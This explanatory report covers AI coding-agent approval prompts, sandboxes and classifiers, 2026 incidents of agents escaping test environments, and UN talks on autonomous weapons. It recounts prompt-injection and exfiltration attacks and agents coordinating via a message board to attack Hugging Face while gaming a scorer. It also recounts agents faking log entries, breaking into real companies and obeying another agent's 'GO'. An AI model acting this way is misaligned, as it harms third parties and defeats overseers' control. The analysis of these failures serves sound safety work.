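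Independent surveys also find a lot of careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Of all the developers, 21 per cent often approved the agent reading passwords and other sensitive files without close review.

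Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 21 per cent approved by default, and 34 per cent had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds". People probably overstate their care, so the true figures may be worse.

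Even an attentive user may not learn much from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. The paper covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports don't show how often agents damage files, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

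Phone users faced this problem before users of coding agents did. Around 2011 and 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or not install the app. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found users paid limited attention to Android permissions and had a limited understanding of them. Approving a coding agent's actions is harder, because the agent chooses commands as it goes and the user has to judge whether each one fits the job.

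### Experienced users approve automatically but interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared interactive Claude Code use among people with different numbers of sessions, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent.

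Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but interruptions could rise even if people were watching less closely, because someone who has turned on automatic approval can no longer refuse a bad action and can only stop it by interrupting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. An interruption may also come too late if the agent has already deleted something. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

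### Sandboxes and what they leave exposed

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. Inside it, commands can read files, change files in the project's folder and contact approved internet addresses without an approval prompt. The operating system enforces these limits on commands and any programs they start.

The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, an agent that follows a planted instruction could send the user's login keys to an attacker. If file access were unrestricted, the agent could change system files to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

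Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the announcement, reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in use inside the company. This figure measures convenience and doesn't show whether anyone reads the remaining prompts more carefully.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it starts with no network access and can typically make changes only in the current workspace. It asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval.

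The sandbox removed most approval prompts, but the remaining ones still annoyed people. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command starting with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and an agent can leak them through an approved internet address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose credential each request carries.

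A tired user can also approve a command that runs outside Claude Code's sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

### A second model in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, here a language model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it later became the default on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

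1. Actions that only read files go ahead, and so do edits inside the project's folder.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.
3. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
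4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode also sets aside allow rules as broad as the Python one, because commands under those rules would otherwise skip the classifier.

The first of the two checks, used alone, would wrongly block 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and miss 6.6 per cent of "overeager" ones, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Adding the second check loosens the limits, reducing wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raising misses to 17 per cent.

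The table shows how often the automatic reviewers failed in different tests.

| Test | Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary use by its staff | 10,000 | Not tested | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Not tested |
| Anthropic, invented data thefts | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not tested |
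| Independent, ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier reviewed | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Independent, ambiguous requests, all actions | 253 | 81.0% | Not given |
| OpenAI, invented overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% | Not tested |

With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed one of these actions, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

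The independent results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). They wrote requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Over a third of the agent's actions were edits to project files, which auto mode never sends to the classifier. The agent could often get the same result as a dangerous command by editing a file. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload. They also tested an early version, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

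A command can also have effects that aren't visible in its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user told Claude Code to install a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote some of the project's source code. The paper proposes instead running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed.

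The classifier has little evidence of an attack if someone tricks the user into making the request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine steps included a hidden instruction to send out login credentials, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The request looked authorised because it came from the user. A sandbox would have stopped the theft by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the upload, so it makes sense to use a sandbox as well as the classifier.

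Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which no attacks on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average in bypass mode, so the test provides evidence mostly about the models rather than the classifier. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a researcher's successful attacks on auto mode in small trials a few weeks later.

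OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it received 720 requests and approved all but seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, instead of stopping for all 720 requests.

In a separate measurement, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of real requests, more than Claude Code's users did, but it also caught 90.3 per cent of the invented overeager actions. This is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of carelessness. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and that it can't catch harm done inside the sandbox.

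### How permissions grow in organisations

When an agent lacks a permission, its task stops and somebody complains, which creates steady pressure to widen access. A permission that the agent no longer needs causes no error, so nobody notices it.

AWS lists one result of overly tight limits among the common mistakes with agents. When an agent hits an access error, staff expand its permissions without investigating whether it should have been attempting the action, and then never withdraw the added permissions.

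Suppose an agent hits two such errors a month, and each leads to a new permission that it needs for only a day. After a year it has 24 unnecessary permissions. If somebody removes the unused ones every quarter, as AWS recommends, the agent never has more than six. AWS also suggests using logs of what an agent has accessed to write a narrower policy.

Personal allowlists grow in a similar way. Anthropic found that the share of users with a rule for shell commands was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that treats those approvals as a preference can turn a few careless clicks into a permanent permission.

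### Is a wider limit safer if people keep it?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that "approval friction harms security" because frustrated users switch to full access or write rules that allow too much. A wider limit that people leave on could then be safer than a narrow one they turn off or ignore.

Whether this is true depends on how many dangerous actions each check catches and how often it is on. The table assumes that users bypass the prompts in a quarter of sessions, as they did in Claude Code, that nobody turns off the classifier, and that dangerous actions are equally common in every session. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and the others come from tests that aren't directly comparable.

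| Check | Caught when the check is on | Sessions with the check on | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, very attentive user | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| Prompts, user like the paid testers | 13.6% | 75% | 10% |
| Classifier, Anthropic's overeager actions | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Classifier, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 19% | 100% | 19% |

The classifier beats the inattentive user in both tests but the attentive user in only one. Whether people read the prompts matters more than the sessions that bypass them.

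Critics can reply that this argument excuses any loosening, because if annoyance justifies widening one limit, it also justifies widening the next. The companies also gain from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

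Other measures can keep people from abandoning a limit without widening it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings that require Codex to stay in its sandbox, so the company's own staff can't choose full access. Better approval prompts might also help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line display of code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action.

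Weapons crews can't click "always allow", so the tight limit on Brimstone's autonomous mode led the RAF to redesign the missile instead.

The existing evidence doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could do serious damage.

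Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that reducing prompts didn't help people block overreach. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. When a model handled some actions and asked about the rest, 54 per cent were blocked. People who set rules in advance got about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40 per cent.

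Most of those people had set their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan's result is evidence against assuming that fewer prompts make people more careful. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because 18 decisions are far fewer than a programmer may face in a day. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, so participants weren't assigned to groups fully at random.

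A better test would randomly assign programmers to different limits and count harm to real systems over several months. It would have to count everyone in their original group, including people who turned their limit off, since that is the behaviour in dispute. One group should have narrow limits that nobody can turn off. If the group with wider limits suffered less harm than both narrow groups, the case for widening would be strong. If the group that couldn't turn its limits off did best, the problem would be that programmers can turn their limits off.

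If serious harm occurred in one session in 1,000, such a trial would need roughly 47,000 sessions in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to one in 2,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough users to do this. They could also commit in advance to narrowing the limit again if harm reached a set rate, which would answer part of the critics' objection.

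## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026: who enforces the limit

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a user's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out, had repeatedly told it to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and roughly as many companies.

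The freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had full access to the live database, so nothing prevented it from deleting data. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when a query came back empty and that he couldn't get the data back, but he managed to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate live databases from those used for development. An agent that ignored a freeze could then damage only a test copy.

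In most of the 2026 incidents, a company had built a barrier or believed that one was in place.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent is given a software flaw and has to use it to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its released products have, to measure what the models could do.

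OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but it let them install software from a package service on its own network. The service had an internet connection, did not keep its users' activity separate, and had security flaws that nobody knew about. In practice, the agents were therefore limited by what they could get the service to do.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the package service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

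The agents were mostly trying to pass tasks that they couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without using the named flaws. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

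The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started still joined in. A few refused. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. It continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation although the other agent had no authority to give it. An enforcement point outside the agents could have checked who had issued the permission.

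It took OpenAI weeks to understand what was happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled the next incident did not know how significant this was.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and caused an outage. Security staff closed one flaw and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the next day.
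- On 13 July, Hugging Face cut the agents off. It announced the intrusion three days later without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- On 19 July, an OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of credentials. By the end of that day, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Investigators connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July.

Fortune (2026) treats the week in which OpenAI didn't know about the breach as one of the main findings. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

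METR's evidence also has a weakness, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries in the record of their own actions. The faking METR found amounted only to small tests, but it is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't change them.

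### Claude models that were told they had no internet

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, which came from an outside partner, Claude was given a fictional scenario and a flag to retrieve from another machine. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

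Anthropic meant the models to stay inside the exercise, but nothing in the network kept them there. The prompts also didn't say which systems were in scope. Anthropic describes the results in an assessment published in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database.
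- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In each case, Claude appeared to be pursuing the flag it had been told to find. Anthropic found no sign that the models had other goals, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

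The Opus 4.7 case closely resembles the Jag Vivek accident. In both, the planners assumed that only the intended target was within reach, but something else there looked enough like the target to be mistaken for it.

Anthropic discovered all four incidents by searching old records. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three of the incidents. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. This search missed some transcripts. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

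### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as simulated. It has since concluded that what Claude wrote didn't justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

To test the explanation, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they were given. Clearer hints that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, although they made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

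The research model is a better example of an honest mistake, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and stopped once it decided that it was. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 couldn't claim to be unsure whether its target was real, because it recognised the company as real and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

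A list of permitted targets would have made it less important whether a machine was real or simulated. If the prompt allows the agent to attack only two named machines, the agent should leave a third machine alone in either case. A program outside the agent could have enforced the same list.

### Unintended actions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases from October's review. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

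Claude was allowed to use the web in these cases, but Anthropic intended it to respect restrictions and leave sensitive forms alone. In practice, the only enforced limits were what the websites and the fetch tool blocked. In most cases Claude seems to have been trying to finish its task, and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the impact was minimal, but outsiders can't check the cases because it didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

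### Three kinds of failure

The incidents involve three kinds of failure, and some involve more than one. The table leaves out the early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic hasn't yet studied in the same depth.

| Case | Was the wall missing? | Did the agent work around a restriction? | Did it mistake real systems for simulated ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | It ignored an instruction | No sign of this |
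| OpenAI's agents | No, but it had unknown flaws | Yes | No, they recognised an outside company |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | It didn't need to escape | It wrote that it did, but the evidence is doubtful |
| Internal research model | Yes | It didn't need to escape | Apparently, until it stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | It didn't need to escape | No, it assumed a real company was in scope |
| Live websites | Claude had web access on purpose | Yes, in most cases | Not reported |

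The easiest failure to fix is a test environment left open to outside networks. Before a test starts, a simple program inside the environment can try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if it succeeds. This check would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the direct route was closed and the agents found an indirect one.

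A mistaken belief is harder to correct because the agent itself judges the evidence. Better evidence helps a confused model, but it had little effect on Mythos 5 until it was conclusive.

### Agents that take more privilege than they need

An agent can also choose a tool with broader permissions than it needs, even when a narrower one is available. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with 11 models and 544 simulated scenarios (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*). In each scenario the agent had six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six could do the job. For instance, to answer a question about today's meetings, one tool might read only the calendar and another might open the whole workspace, including email.

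The test also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns and could retry, switch to another narrow tool or use a broad one. Yang and colleagues counted a failure if the agent used a broad tool while it still had a narrow one to try.

Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in five scenarios, but switched to a broad tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. About nine in ten of its failures came after something had gone wrong with a narrow tool.

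Some of these choices look reasonable. A person whose first two tools had failed might also try a different kind, and the agent had permission to use all six. So the test is evidence that agents tend to escalate, not that they break rules. The same tendency appeared at OpenAI, where most of the problems arose on tasks that no model had ever solved.

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce it. A prompt that told agents to prefer narrow tools and retry before escalating helped, but less once the tools started failing. The table compares two kinds of training.

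| Model | Training | Excess privilege before | Excess privilege after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | General safety | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General safety | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Privilege choices | 64.9% | 27.0% |

The general safety training cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model used excess privilege more often. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a less privileged tool for a harmless one seem to be separate skills. Training on privilege choices cut the rate of excess privilege use by more than half with little loss of general ability, but Qwen3-8B still used too much privilege in over a quarter of scenarios.

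Training can also make a model more likely to cheat. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or probing the limits of tools, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the cybersecurity tests. In one case OpenAI found, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. The Hugging Face attack started with cheating on a task, although such cheating is not the same as escaping a sandbox.

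### Can an agent enforce its own limits?

The best argument for training agents to respect limits is that external barriers fail. When Anthropic's test environment was accidentally online, only Claude's own behaviour could prevent an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Blocking the network can't solve this problem if the test requires internet access.

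Agents' self-restraint can also improve a lot. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and harness could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

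But 30 per cent is far too high for a model that could attack real systems, and even a low rate becomes a problem when a company runs many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. The table shows the chance that at least one agent gets out if OpenAI runs 20,000, some of them look for a way out, and each search has a small, independent chance of success.

| Share of agents that look for a way out | 1 search in 1,000 succeeds | 1 search in 10,000 succeeds |
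|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

In this example, making agents ten times less likely to look for a way out helps as much as making the wall ten times harder to get through, and doing both helps most. But the calculation understates the risk because the searches aren't independent. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery went onto a message board where hundreds of others could use it. An agent that works for days also gets many more attempts than one that stops after an hour.

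OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring that covers each whole run, since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless.

External monitors also have weaknesses. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. OpenAI's monitors also read reasoning, and OpenAI found them very effective on its own incident. This may be because OpenAI's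 agents often wrote openly that they were doing something unauthorised, while Mythos 5 wrote a justification for what it was doing.

It therefore makes sense to combine checks based only on an agent's actions with checks that also use its reasoning. Enforcement should not rely solely on either kind of check or on the agent's good behaviour.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now training models to report that a task is broken, ask for clarification or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. This training addresses the cause more directly than another layer of containment would. But it is difficult to get right, because a model rewarded for stopping may learn to report that hard tasks are impossible.

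### No live internet, and a stop within 35 seconds

After the incidents, both companies removed much of the access that had made the incidents possible. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks attempts to probe a boundary before they run, ends the task, and alerts a person.

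OpenAI moved its frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find these gaps in a deliberate test, but they also show that its first attempt at stronger containment wasn't good enough.

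A model trained offline, with only an imitation of the internet, may have more reason to assume that the next internet it reaches is also an imitation. Nobody seems to have measured this effect yet. One way to reduce the risk would be to reward models during training for treating every outside system as real.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out these safeguards from research to release, including a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

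1. A monitor notices a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. An agent needs new output from its model for every step. The next time the job asks for some, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has stopped the job, the software refuses.

The software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request, so each job in effect has a credential that lasts about half a minute, and a stop can take up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request. The usual drawback of this fail-safe default is that a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, much as one expired certificate halted O2's data network.

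The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system triggers the stop. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop. In August OpenAI said that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If 700 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 4,900 actions in 35 seconds and 252,000 in 30 minutes. Noticing the problem can take much longer, and at OpenAI it took days.

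Automatic stops remove some of this delay. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. A false alarm then wastes some computing time, which is a small loss compared with a break-in.

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it started. Some of the ExploitGym agents left behind programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished. Whoever halts an agent also has to shut down its sandbox and cancel its credentials.

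### Why a missile is easier to contain

A missile that can't receive messages has to carry all of its limits on board. Nobody can build a Control Room for a Brimstone in flight, because the missile doesn't need permission for its next step and jamming could block an order to stop. OpenAI's agents run on OpenAI's computers, so the company can enforce limits from outside the agents and refuse their next step at any time. The Hugging Face attack happened partly because OpenAI hadn't fully used this advantage.

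But Brimstone doesn't look for ways around its limits, and it destroys itself if it finds no target. An ExploitGym agent that found no solution could keep trying for days, and many agents treated the limits as another problem to solve. An enemy can game a weapon's limits, for example by putting out decoys. Outsiders can game an AI agent's limits by planting instructions, which Progent is meant to stop, and the agent can game them too.

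Engineers can learn a lot about a missile's self-destruct mechanism by firing the missile many times, because the missile isn't trying to defeat the mechanism. A thousand runs in which an agent stays in its sandbox are weaker evidence that the sandbox works, since the agent may have had easy tasks and no reason to leave. A better test gives a capable model an impossible task, plenty of time and an explicit instruction to find a way out, all inside a second barrier. OpenAI's October exercise was closer to this, and the company says its strongest models now test the containment continually. Each new model may find gaps that the last one couldn't.

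## The UN text and the US directive: do preset limits amount to human control?

Governments have spent 12 years discussing autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons, the treaty whose 1996 protocol limits how long scattered mines can stay live. One of their main disagreements is whether people still control a weapon if they set its limits, launch it and then can't intervene. Campaigners and many diplomats want "meaningful human control", a contested standard for how far people must understand, direct and answer for what an autonomous system does.

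### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), covers any system that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still meets this definition if its target parameters are set beforehand, however small its engagement box.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

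- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself.
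- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These limits amount to an engagement box with a cap on the number of attacks, but the draft sets no maximum for any of them, while the 1996 mine protocol sets limits of 30 and 120 days. A weapon that searches 1,000 square kilometres for nine hours could satisfy the UN draft if the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control its effects.

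The draft also accepts self-destruction in place of a way to recall the weapon. A munition cut off by blocked communications would therefore comply if it destroyed itself when its time limit expired.

A separate paragraph prohibits using these weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. Preset limits are one way to comply. A commander can't predict every vehicle a weapon will come across, but can choose a short flight and an area with few civilians.

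### "Control and human judgment"

By July 2026 the group had a draft report. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, the report's paragraph on human control kept the limits on target type, time, area and number of engagements, and allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets or mission parameters. The December draft had ruled out only significant changes by the weapon itself.

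The International Committee of the Red Cross supported the draft as the basis for a treaty, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow the rest to target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of the other parties could block a decision.

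At the group's last session, which began on 31 August, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". "Human" describes both words in the older phrase but may describe only "judgment" in the newer one, so "control" could include control by a timer or a line of software.

Delegates disagreed about the change, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel supported it because the older phrase could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously. In its view, people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that the law may require. Greece preferred the older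 phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" linked to both words.

They also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. The Red Cross argued that every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures, even if the details vary, but Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also asked the group to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the revised text had left out.

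On 4 September the chair explained for the record what the definition means by a "specific group of targets". A United Nations transcript of the meeting gives the example of a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified. A weapon that selects its own targets within a class still falls within the definition.

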